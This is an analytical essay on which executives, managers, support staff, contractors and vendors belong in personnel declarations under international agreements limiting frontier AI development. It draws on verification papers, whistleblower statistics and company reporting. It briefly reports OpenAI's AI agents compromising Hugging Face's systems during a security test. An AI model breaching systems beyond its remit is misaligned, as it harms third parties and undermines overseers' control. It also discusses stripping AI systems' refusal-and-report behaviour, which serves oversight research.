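# Which managers, support staff, contractors and vendors to include in declarations of frontier AI personnel

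## What a personnel declaration is, and whom current proposals leave out

*Frontier AI developers* are the few companies that train and improve the most capable AI models, or models close to them. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and China's DeepSeek. One training run can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months, so a developer needs many people besides its researchers. Executives decide which projects get the chips and for how long (*compute allocation*). Cloud companies often run the datacentres. *Vendors* sell the developer labelled data, outside testing or computing power, and *contractors* work for it without being its employees, directly or through an agency.

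Some researchers want states to limit or halt frontier AI work by international agreement. Rival states would not take each other's word that they were complying. The standard solution in arms control is for each state to formally declare what it has or does, and for somebody else to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent. Under the Convention, states declare relevant activities to an international body, the OPCW, whose inspectors may see facility records and interview staff.

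A *personnel declaration* would do the same for people. It is a state's formal statement of who works on frontier AI. The *declaring state* submits it and answers for its accuracy. The *verifier* checks it, and could be an international agency or the rival state. A *named entry* gives an individual's name, role and employer. A *counted entry* gives only a number, such as forty electricians at one datacentre. A *company entry* names a supplier, which must then produce staff for interview on request. The *coverage rule* is the text that sets who must appear and in which form. It has to draw a line somewhere between the person who designs the training method and the person who cleans the office. The usual grounds for including someone are that they could rebuild the work elsewhere, could start or stop it, or would see a violation.

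### What a verifier does with the list

The first use of a declaration is in interviews, because without a list of personnel the inspected state can choose whom the verifier meets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not gone through formal peer review, describes six separate ways to check compliance, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work. The premise is that large groups struggle to keep secrets. An employee may reveal a violation unintentionally, because a story agreed among many people tends to become inconsistent in its details. To protect trade secrets, Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to a narrow scope that both sides agree on beforehand.

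Whistleblowing measures also depend on the list. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees regularly meet the verifier in person, so that a state cannot secretly cut potential whistleblowers off from the verifier. They also suggest showing employees some of their employer's claims in confidence, so that those who know the facts can spot false ones. Both measures require the verifier to know who the employees are. If everyone on the list gets a meeting, attending one doesn't identify anyone as an informer.

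A list of AI staff would also let a verifier notice when someone leaves a declared employer and does not appear at another. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, addressed a similar risk by keeping Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. People also change their work without changing employer. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic, while it delayed training its next flagship model, moved dozens of engineers from expanding capabilities to safety, monitoring and compliance, with more than 100 others due to follow. An annual state declaration could miss such a shift for months, whether staff moved into capabilities work or out of it.

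The last use, spotting hidden projects, follows from the others. A secret project has to find its skilled people somewhere, most likely at an organisation the verifier already knows, and several unexplained departures from one team are a reason to ask questions. The telling witness may not be a researcher at all. Baker and colleagues imagine a state that builds a datacentre under water to hide it from satellites. Few companies have experience of such construction, so the state might have to hire one of them, and that company's staff could then talk. (How far any of this works against accomplices who are few, loyal and well watched is unclear, as Baker and colleagues themselves say.)

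### The state of play at the end of 2026

No personnel declaration for AI is in force, and no government appears to have published a draft that would require one. The closest official talks are between the United States and China. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and a channel for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both a day later, calling the talks an AI dialogue, as ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*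 (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks. The same article reports that Beijing objected to the US Commerce Department's restrictions on remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, imposed three days before the meeting.

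The two governments have not publicly described anything that requires a list of people. An alert channel relies on each government to report its own accidents. A list becomes useful once states agree on a limit that one of them might secretly break, and they have not agreed on one.

The companies have gone somewhat further than the governments, though only domestically. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published principles for a US federal law that include embedded assessors, who are independent experts with the same access as employees. OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities (People Matters, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*). Embedded assessors would meet a developer's staff every day, more often than most inspectors could expect to, but they would work under American law,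 and no foreign state would receive a register of whom they had met. Among scholars, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

### The draft agreement and its gap

Only a proposal from outside government contains actual treaty language about people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction. They concede that the political will for it does not exist. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest training runs and track AI chips. The draft would also restrict research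 that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. A technical body with a research division would classify that research as *controlled*, which states monitor, or *prohibited*, which they stop.

Article VIII(4) bars states from assisting prohibited research, for example by funding, hosting, supervising or teaching it, procuring for it, or supplying controlled chips. Scher and colleagues explain this breadth with the case of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three states should be responsible for its own part.

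Article IX then sets out how to check compliance, but its checks cover far fewer people. The United States and China would interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics or now work in adjacent areas. Monitoring of employment status covers the same researchers. The third mechanism would place auditors inside selected high-risk organisations. The version of *Article IX* on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would have states monitor researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs, but it covers the same people.

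A finance director might approve the money for a banned line of research, and a cloud manager might find the machines for it. Their state has a duty to prevent both acts. Because neither is a researcher, neither is in the group that Article IX singles out for interviews, and nobody would notice if either changed jobs.

The draft partly addresses this. Its list of mechanisms is expressly open-ended, so the research division could add managers later. An embedded auditor would presumably meet the finance director. Article X protects all whistleblowers, explicitly including contractors, suppliers and public officials, and offers asylum to them and their families. The cloud manager could therefore approach the verifier with good protection, but Article IX gives the verifier no way to initiate contact and does not require states to provide any list of people.

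Chip monitoring only partly makes up for leaving out the people who provide money and hosting, which arguably matter only if they lead to computation. Under the draft, inspectors would watch every cluster larger than 16 H100s (the H100 is an Nvidia AI chip) or the equivalent. That works for big training runs but poorly for research. Scher's 2026 paper cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Experiments of that size would fall below the draft's threshold, so the verifier would depend on witnesses to learn about them, and the person who approved the budget is one of the better witnesses.

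Scher's paper comes closer to a personnel declaration than anything else in this literature. It catalogues 28 ways to verify research restrictions and assumes that organisations and individuals who pose a significant risk of doing restricted research would declare themselves to the verifier and accept monitoring. Unlike in a state declaration, no government vouches for the result. The criterion is still the risk of doing research, which Scher judges by how close someone's legitimate work is to restricted research, or by their expertise and resources. One mechanism is called interviews with "researchers and relevant officials", but its description covers only researchers. Officials also appear under lie detection, where Scher would have interviewers question those likely to know of covert projects.

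The most inclusive measure in the catalogue would have high-risk organisations periodically submit statements, signed by five or more employees from different divisions, that no restricted research is under way. This would at least bring in people from outside the laboratory, though Scher expects it to do little against a highly competent adversary.

### How many people, and which ones

Scher and colleagues justify the focus on researchers by arguing that they are scarce, and that if few people can advance the frontier, states can keep track of many of them. In the notes to Article IX, they estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the group critical to frontier development numbers in the hundreds. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the relevant hardware companies employ around a million.

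These figures are rougher than they look. For the 5,000, Scher and colleagues added up the names credited on six model papers and announcements, from OpenAI's GPT-5 (470) to Moonshot's Kimi K2 (168), and reached 2,708. They then nearly doubled the sum to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that publish no usable lists. The "hundreds" relies on an interview in which David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, put the number of people he would trust with a huge computing budget at "sub-150", which is one executive's opinion rather than a count. The million adds up companies' entire workforces, using figures from different years. More than half of it comes from Samsung and Huawei, which both employ large numbers of people to make phones and other goods. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and suspect that the crucial hardware researchers number only a few thousand. In the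 2026 paper, Scher settles on tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure for the researchers who matter.

None of these estimates separately counts cloud staff, data labellers, outside testers or the executives who allocate computing power. Scher and colleagues do consider wider monitoring for hardware. States could monitor individual chip designers and manufacturing engineers if they accepted the cost. A cheaper option is to monitor the semiconductor companies instead, since a few rogue engineers could hardly build a chip factory alone. This second option is close to a company entry.

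Baker and colleagues approached the numbers from the other end and counted the people whom developers credit on particular models:

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

Companies use "core" differently. The label covers 30 per cent of the people credited on GPT-4 and 57 per cent of those credited on Gemini. Total counts can differ even for one public paper. Scher and colleagues count 559 authors on the Llama 3 paper, while Baker and colleagues, who left out listed external collaborators, count 529 contributors. If a coverage rule refers only to "contributors" without defining the term, developers will therefore interpret it differently.

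The larger problem is the people these counts leave out. Baker and colleagues warn that the lists probably omit staff who could report certain violations, such as those who build and maintain datacentres, employees of supplier companies, and the developer's own product staff. GPT-4 is the clearest case. OpenAI's paper thanks Microsoft Azure, the cloud service, for designing and managing the infrastructure, which suggests to Baker and colleagues that Azure's staff are not among the 287. If so, a state that copied its declaration from the credits would omit them.

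That omission matters more as AI research is automated. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement enters into force, and a violator would then need computing power but very few human experts. Baker and colleagues suggest that the people still involved would be organisational leaders, staff who build or maintain datacentres, and people who oversee AI systems in use. Hardly any of them would count as researchers under Article IX.

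## Deciding why a person belongs on the list

If the people who remain after automation are managers, technicians and overseers, then "researcher" is a poor test for who should appear in a declaration. It is more useful to ask why the verifier would want to know about a person. The three usual reasons are know-how, control and observation. Someone has *know-how* if another group that hired them could rebuild frontier work much faster than it could from published papers. Someone has *control* if they can start the work, supply it with money or chips, or stop it. *Observation* applies to anyone who would see a violation during their normal work, even if they didn't recognise it as one.

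Neither Scher's catalogue nor the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sorts people by these three reasons, which can overlap. A chief scientist probably has know-how, control and sight of the work, but many people have only one. An engineer who left a developer last spring to teach has the know-how but no longer sees the work. A finance director who approves chip rentals has control, but couldn't train a model and may never enter a datacentre. A technician who replaces faulty chips in a datacentre sees which machines are busy but has no say in how they are used.

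The reasons for listing someone also last for different lengths of time. Control ends when a person leaves the job. They keep their know-how, which fades over years, so a list built around know-how must include former staff. A former technician can still describe what happened while she worked there, but not what has happened since.

The reason for listing someone should determine the form of the entry. Names are useful when the verifier must find the same person again, next year or in another job, as with people listed for their know-how and usually those listed for their control. A count is often enough for people listed for what they can observe. If the verifier knows that about forty technicians work at a site, it can ask to meet five of them, even if half the forty are new since the last declaration. An entry for the whole company suits suppliers with huge or fast-changing staffs. Baker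 and colleagues note that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC have around 100,000 employees each, so they would mostly have only the most relevant people visit the verifier regularly. A register naming everyone who can build a frontier model would interest recruiters, foreign intelligence services and perhaps the declaring state's own police, which is a good reason to use counts where they are enough.

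### Each use of the list favours a different reason

Suppose two governments agree to declare their "key AI personnel". One has in mind scientists who might leave for a secret laboratory, and the other has in mind people who would notice secret computing. Both could comply in good faith but exchange very different lists, and each would then suspect the other of cheating. Negotiators therefore need to agree on what the list is for before they discuss job titles.

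Tracking moves between employers requires declarations to list people with know-how by name, as David Luan's career shows. In *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, a podcast interview from August 2025, he told Alex Heath that he led research and engineering at OpenAI until 2020, ran the language-model effort at Google, co-founded the start-up Adept and went to Amazon in 2024 with most of Adept's technical team. He has since left Amazon too, according to GeekWire. A count of engineers per company would have shown a small change at each step. Named entries would have shown several people who had worked together leaving one employer and joining another. If a similar group left to staff a secret project, named entries would show them leaving but not joining another employer.

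Confidential meetings with possible whistleblowers call for people who could have observed a violation, and who they are depends on the kind of violation. Baker and colleagues identify the likely witnesses to several kinds. If a developer lies about how it trained or deployed a model, the witnesses are the researchers and engineers who worked on it and the officials who ordered or coordinated the lie. If it secretly uses a datacentre that the verifier already knows about, the people who manage that computing cluster would know too. A hidden datacentre has many more witnesses: builders, maintenance and security staff, suppliers of chips and energy, and the people who handle its finance, procurement and legal work. Few of these people need to work for an AI developer. Scher and colleagues also want whistleblowers to report the diversion of chips from monitoring as they leave the factory, which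 an AI researcher might never hear about.

Control over decisions matters more in interviews about a particular claim. If a declaration shows 3,000 chips idle in March, a technician can say whether they were idle, but only a manager can say who decided to leave them idle and why. The verifier would want to interview both and compare their answers.

When the aim is to find hidden projects, it is harder to give one reason for listing people, because hidden projects differ. Scher considers three kinds of violator: a covert state programme, a generally law-abiding established developer, and a rogue academic or other researcher with few resources. A list organised by employer works best for the established developer. The state programme would probably recruit from such developers, so tracking named people who have the know-how gives some chance of noticing it. The rogue academic may work alone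 with a handful of chips, and will be on the list only if the coverage rule extends to universities. Extending it that far would mean declaring a great many people who have done nothing unusual in order to watch a few who, in Scher's judgement, are likely to make slow progress or none.

### The case for a short list

A fairly short list might be enough for tracking know-how. Heath asked Luan how many people could conceive and train a frontier model as a whole, and Luan answered "sub-150", which the treaty notes on the If Anyone Builds It website also quote. Luan said about 500 others would be extremely valuable to a project that already had enough of the 150, and put the total at probably less than 1,000.

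Luan explains that in ordinary software, a manager can give one person the save button and another the cloud storage. Frontier training can't be divided that way, because the team delivers a single model and each person's decisions interfere with everyone else's, sometimes unpredictably. Adding average people therefore helps little, and Luan compares the work to a sports team. If he is right, a secret project could not make up for a lack of experienced people by hiring many others, and a verifier that knew where the thousand were working could significantly constrain it. A list of a thousand names is also manageable, since a small office could check most of them by telephone.

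There are several problems with relying on this. Luan says that some of the best people in the field started only three or four years earlier, and that newcomers from physics or quantitative finance become useful very quickly. A list drawn up in 2026 could therefore be badly out of date by 2030, and a patient government might train its own experts and never declare them. Luan also says the newcomers need a few veterans around them, so the veterans would still be worth watching. He may well be right about scarcity, but he was not a neutral observer, because he was explaining why companies pay these people so much and had recently moved to Amazon as part of such a deal.

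The interview question was also about expensive training runs, so the "sub-150" figure doesn't apply to a research ban. An agreement that restricts research would cover much cheaper experiments, so Scher estimates that the relevant researchers number in the tens of thousands.

A government also knows who is on its own list. It could leave all of its declared experts in their usual jobs, where the verifier expects to find them, and have a few advise a hidden team in the evenings. Employment records would show nothing unusual. The verifier would need someone who had seen the hidden team to report it, and the short list would probably not include that person.

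### The case for a long list, with the arithmetic

The case for a long list starts from the premise of Baker and colleagues that large groups struggle to keep secrets. A simple formula shows how much size might matter. Suppose that n people know about a violation, and that each has the same probability p of revealing it within a year, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one reveals it is

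1 − (1 − p)^n

This example assumes that p is 0.5 per cent, a figure not based on any measurement. The chance is then about 35 per cent with 85 people, the number of core contributors OpenAI credited on GPT-4, and about 76 per cent with all 287 contributors. It reaches 50 per cent with 139 people and 90 per cent with 460.

Some evidence on p exists, and it is less encouraging. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used the same expression to model how long conspiracies survive. It estimated p from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld treatment from men with syphilis, and misleading forensic testimony at the FBI. The estimates run from about 0.0004 to 0.025 per cent per person per year. At those rates, the chance that 287 people would expose a violation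 in a year is between about 0.1 and 7 per cent.

Grimes meant these as lower bounds, and he deliberately overstated how many people knew each secret. For PRISM he counted the agency's entire staff of 30,000. For the FBI he counted 500 forensic staff, although only 28 worked on the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. Using 28 instead of 500 in his formula raises p to about 0.44 per cent, close to the assumed figure. The number who knew was presumably between 28 and 500, since the problems went beyond hair. But his estimates are also biased upward, because he could study only secrets that came out. So p might be 0.5 per cent or a hundredth of that. For 287 people, the result is 76 per cent with the higher value and just over 1 per cent with the lower.

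The assumption that people decide independently is even weaker. Colleagues on one project share managers and a security department, and a government running a secret programme will choose people who are unlikely to talk. Suppose that half the time the state has screened everyone so well that nobody talks, and that the rest of the time the formula holds. The chance that someone talks then halves, to about 17 per cent for 85 people and 38 per cent for 287, and it can't pass 50 per cent however many colleagues the verifier adds. Waiting another year doesn't raise that limit, because a perfectly screened group stays silent in the second year too.

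Including people from a different employer makes it possible to exceed that ceiling. Suppose some of the people who know about the violation work for a cloud company, and there is an independent 50% chance that the state has silenced them.

| Who knows about the violation | Chance of exposure if anyone might talk | Chance if the state has silenced each employer's staff half the time |
|---|---|---|
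| 85 people at the developer | 35% | 17% |
| 287 people at the developer | 76% | 38% |
| 574 people at the developer | 94% | 47% |
| 287 at the developer and 85 at the cloud company | 85% | 49% |

In the middle column, doubling the developer's group is clearly better than adding 85 outsiders. In the right-hand column, adding the 85 outsiders is slightly better than adding 287 colleagues, because the state would have to succeed twice to keep the secret.

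This works only to the extent that the two employers are separate. In a state-run project, one security service might vet both staffs, and the cloud staff would then be no more useful than extra colleagues. A foreign supplier's employees are probably the hardest for the state to silence, but they live in another country, so that country's declaration would have to cover them.

Also, only people who know something count toward n in the formula. A thousand canteen workers who never see a computer add nothing to it, however many employers they have. But a person may not need to know much. If the verifier shows a technician the declared use of her building, and she says that a hall declared half-empty runs day and night, she has revealed a violation without knowing there was one. A long list is useful if many of the people on it have this kind of knowledge.

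### Who has come forward in the past

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 across 15 industries. At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers were insiders, meaning employees of the organisation that did wrong, and about 80 per cent of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives. The two definite outsiders were Harry Markopolos, the analyst who reported Bernard Madoff's fraud, and Erin Brockovich, the legal clerk who investigated a polluted water supply.

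This evidence is too thin to justify limiting the list to the developer's own middle and senior staff, though it points that way. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small, includes only people whose tips succeeded, and leans towards famous cases. A cleaner's tip may be less likely to become famous than an executive's. Even if the sample were representative of all whistleblowers, 27 insiders out of 30 would be compatible with a true share from about 73 to 98 per cent. Beri and Baker also do not compare the share of managers in their sample with the share in the workforce, so their figures cannot show how likely any one manager is to speak.

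Who counts as an insider also depends on who commits the violation. If a cloud company hides a datacentre for a government, the insiders are that company's engineers, and the AI developer's staff may know nothing about it. Insiders are not always employees, either. Edward Snowden, who revealed PRISM, one of Grimes's three secrets, was a contractor.

Beri and Baker also found that at least 90 per cent of their whistleblowers understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, and that between 20 and 33 per cent had taken part in it. People who see only a fragment seem rarely to come forward, or at least rarely to become known for it. So a verifier should probably expect reports from people who have control or a good view of the whole project, and should question the technicians instead of waiting for them to report.

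Reports may also come too late. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the problem, but half of them made it to somebody inside the organisation. In the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, the wrongdoing typically lasted about three years, and a secret AI project could finish sooner. More than 80 per cent of the whistleblowers had gone to an outside body by their last report, and regular meetings with the verifier might let people skip reporting internally first.

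The risks to whistleblowers are another reason for a longer list. Of the 30 whistleblowers, between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation and four received death threats. If only twenty people ever meet the verifier, a government that learns of a tip has twenty suspects. With three hundred, the source is harder to identify, and people who know that may be more willing to talk. Beri and Baker recommend anonymous reporting for this reason, along with legal protection and rewards of perhaps 10 to 30 per cent of any resulting fine. Scher and colleagues also consider paying whistleblowers under an international agreement, but warn that other governments may see it as paying citizens to defect. They have some hope that conscience will lead people inside a secret superintelligence project to report it, since those people may be frightened of it themselves. Beri and Baker found an apparent moral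 motive in at least 87 per cent of their cases and a financial one in 27 per cent, though large rewards were seldom available.

### When AI does the research

Automation may shrink the groups that this reasoning relies on. Once AI systems can do the research and, as Scher puts it, "only compute is needed", know-how is no longer much of a reason to list anyone. Even with a complete register of Luan's thousand, a verifier would then be tracking people the violator could do without.

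It is hard to judge from outside how close that point is, because much of the 2026 evidence on how much research AI now does comes from the developers themselves. Scher describes companies that are working to automate their engineers and researchers, with humans still important, and expects the balance to shift substantially toward AI within several years. His sources for this include a plan that OpenAI's leaders published in June 2026. A company raising money has an interest in sounding advanced. Under an agreement the incentive might reverse, since a state that admitted its AI could do research would invite tighter control of its chips. The verifier would have to ask the people who review the AI systems' work, which is reason enough to list them.

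This could greatly reduce the chance of detection. If a project needs 20 people instead of 287, a p of 0.5 per cent gives about a 10 per cent chance of exposure in a year, or 5 per cent if the state has screened everyone in half of cases. To match the 35 per cent chance that 85 people gave, p would have to rise above 2 per cent. A government can also choose 20 people much more carefully than 300.

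Of the people Baker and colleagues expect to remain, overseers are the group whose numbers depend most on how much human oversight is required, which negotiators can partly decide. An agreement that required developers to keep a minimum number of people reviewing AI research would also guarantee a minimum number of witnesses. A hidden project would ignore the requirement, so this mainly helps at declared sites.

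Most witnesses to a hidden site would be people who deal with buildings, power and chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them and estimates that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further tracing, which is roughly the most a hidden cluster could contain. It concludes that nobody can rule out with full confidence a hidden facility with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a site with 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts, which some naval reactors can supply. A state might therefore hide the power supply too, but it would need reactor operators and electricians who knew, or could guess, what the power was for, and none of them would appear on a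 list of AI researchers.

Whether control gains as much importance as observation depends on how far a shortage of computing power holds back frontier research, which Scher says is not publicly established. He cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that several of the most important algorithmic innovations bring different benefits at small and large scale. If automated researchers have to test their ideas on big clusters, the manager who allocates chips largely decides what they can discover, and she belongs on the list by name. If they need only a few machines, a violator may not need any manager's approval and there may be hardly anyone to observe the work, so no rule about which people to list would help much.

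To replace the missing human witnesses, Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require developers to train their automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A violator would then have to remove that behaviour or build systems without it, which for now requires people who could reveal the violation. If states adopted such a rule, the human engineers with permission to retrain or reconfigure these systems would deserve named entries, even if they did no research.

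## Executives and managers who allocate computing power

In a big company, different people provide the chips, money, staff and permission that a large training run needs. No developer publishes a complete chart of who must agree before a run begins, but one can reconstruct much of the chain of approval from interviews, press reports and company policies, mostly about OpenAI and Google.

### From proposal to launch

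A run begins as a proposal that competes with many others. In Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that every one to two months he and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki rank about 300 projects in a spreadsheet and allocate chips accordingly. They also decide on staff. Chen said the two had spent half a year building a strong team for pre-training, the first stage of training a model. Two people therefore decide most of what a research group of about 500 can do, although Chen added that researchers are creative about making "backroom deals" for chips.

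He also said that exploratory research uses more computing power than training the finished model. If an agreement restricts research, a rule that covers only the people who approve flagship runs would therefore leave out the managers who allocate more than half of the computing power used for research and training.

Someone must divide the company's chips between research, products and paying customers. At Google this decision reaches the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In CRN's *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise* (2026), he says that the first priority for TPUs, Google's own AI chips, is whatever the company needs to compete at the frontier. Others inside Google lose out as a result. The Star's *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes former researcher Andrew Dai as saying that a large training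 run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter. A developer that secretly started a large run on its declared chips would also have to take them from other users, and a verifier could ask those users when they lost access.

The run also needs a site, and the executive in charge of infrastructure has to commit the machines there and keep them running until it finishes. GPT-6 Astra used more than 100,000 GPUs at one of the datacentres in OpenAI's Stargate programme, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Uday Ruddarraju has been in charge of infrastructure at OpenAI since October 2026 and previously worked on a run of similar size at xAI, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation to a former xAI executive*. A declaration should include him for his experience with runs of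 this size as well as his control of the machines.

Spending approval comes much earlier than the other approvals. Fortune (2025) describes how OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, agreed on a deal worth tens of billions of dollars for chips that would draw roughly six gigawatts. The company may have paid for the chips long before a researcher proposes a run, and no finance director needs to approve that run. Finance approvers matter more when a developer rents extra capacity or somebody equips a hidden site. Some of these approvers work at other companies. Constantin notes that Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion in lease and power payments at an OpenAI project in Ohio, so somebody at Nvidia approved that guarantee.

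The last approval concerns safety and security. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees these decisions. If a model reaches the framework's "Critical" risk level during development, OpenAI requires safeguards at that stage as well as before release. A violator could skip this approval, but it would still need the people who control the chips.

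The chain of approval can be much shorter. Before 2023, researchers at Google Brain, one of the two laboratories that Google merged into Google DeepMind, received credits and bought computing time in an internal market. Anna Goldie, a former researcher, told Bloomberg that colleagues pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. No senior manager had to choose those experiments. Goldie later co-founded a start-up, Ricursive Intelligence, which has raised $335 million. She says she no longer needs to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission" because she and her co-founder can decide. A rule that used a large company's job titles to determine who must be declared would fit neither arrangement.

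### Stopping a run, and starting it again

OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is the best public evidence that people inside a developer can stop a very large run. In July, its AI agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted that run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Smaller-scale training had continued in the meantime (Fortune, 2026), so whoever made the decision could hold one run and leave others going.

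Neither of OpenAI's posts names that person. Chief executive Sam Altman publicly explained the pause, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, and the Preparedness Framework leaves such decisions to "OpenAI Leadership". Insiders presumably know who decided. A verifier would most want to meet whoever approved the restart, because that person had to judge that the run met the new requirements and would know the evidence for that judgement.

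Staff well below the executives can also stop a run. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These engineers can't launch a run, because a launch needs agreement from everyone who controls something essential. That is a reason to declare the people who can start a run by name and the on-call engineers only by number. The engineers are valuable mainly as witnesses, because they see the alarms.

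The episode is weaker evidence about how managers would act under an international agreement. OpenAI stopped its own run for its own reasons, and nobody knows whether the same managers would refuse a run that their government wanted.

### How far up and how far down

A workable test for control is whether a run could have gone ahead without a particular person's consent. It produces a fairly short list. Palazzolo's *OpenAI*, an organisation chart that The Information updated in July 2026, shows more than 30 people with power in a company of roughly 4,500. If ten developers each declared 30 to 50 people on this ground, the total would be 300 to 500 names, no more than half of Luan's thousand. One possible division is this:

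| Role | What the verifier would ask about | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and president | Which projects take priority, and on whose orders | Named |
| Heads of research, infrastructure and security | Who received which chips, where and for how long | Named |
| Programme managers | Schedules, delays and projects that lost chips | Named for runs above an agreed size, otherwise counted |
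| Finance approvers | Purchases and rentals of chips, buildings and power | Named above an agreed sum |
| Board members | What the board approved and what managers told it | Chair and safety committee named |
| Investors | Rights to appoint directors or block spending | Named if they hold such rights |
| Officials | Public money, licences and orders for AI work | By office, with the current holder's name |

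Among lower-level managers, programme managers are the hardest to classify. They seldom decide who gets chips, but they keep the schedule, which a hidden run would disrupt. Declaring all of them would include people who coordinate product launches and office moves, so the size of the runs they schedule is a better criterion than their job title.

Most outside directors see what managers choose to show them, a few times a year. The exception at OpenAI is the board's safety committee, which can delay a model's release until the company resolves safety concerns, as Quartz reported in 2024. A director would matter more to a verifier if the committee also had to approve training at the Critical level.

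The size of a shareholding is a poor guide to control. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of the company, but the OpenAI Foundation, with a slightly smaller stake, had the right to appoint the board. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed investor bought only 1 per cent of the main Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, which develops large AI models, and received one of three board seats. A 10 per cent threshold, for example, would cover Microsoft but miss the ByteDance investor, so the coverage rule should depend on the right to appoint directors or veto spending.

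Officials may know about a run without having any say in it. OpenAI told the White House that it planned to delay Astra's release, and a White House official called this voluntary in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In a state project, officials would be in charge. General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and hid its purpose from most of its workers. In February 1944 the War Secretary and the Army's chief of staff briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives so that Congress would fund the project without most members knowing what the money was for. Those three congressmen would have been good witnesses, but a list of physicists would have left them out.

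Requiring a government to list the offices that fund or direct frontier AI has some value, even though a government with a secret programme will not declare its director. A false list puts the government's denial in writing, where officials who know better may see it. The United States and China would both resist letting a rival question their ministers. They might accept interviews with the civil servants who manage programmes and budgets, limited to narrow questions agreed in advance, as Baker and colleagues recommend for companies.

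The names go out of date quickly at every level. Constantin's report traces the recent changes at OpenAI. Sachin Katti joined from Intel in late 2025, took over Stargate in March 2026 and was due to hand infrastructure to Ruddarraju within weeks of the October announcement. The datacentre chief, Chris Malone, had left by September, after the company divided his job among three executives, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*. Peter Hoeschele, who was central to Stargate, went to Meta with two colleagues. Declarations submitted each January would have missed Katti's entire time in charge of Stargate.

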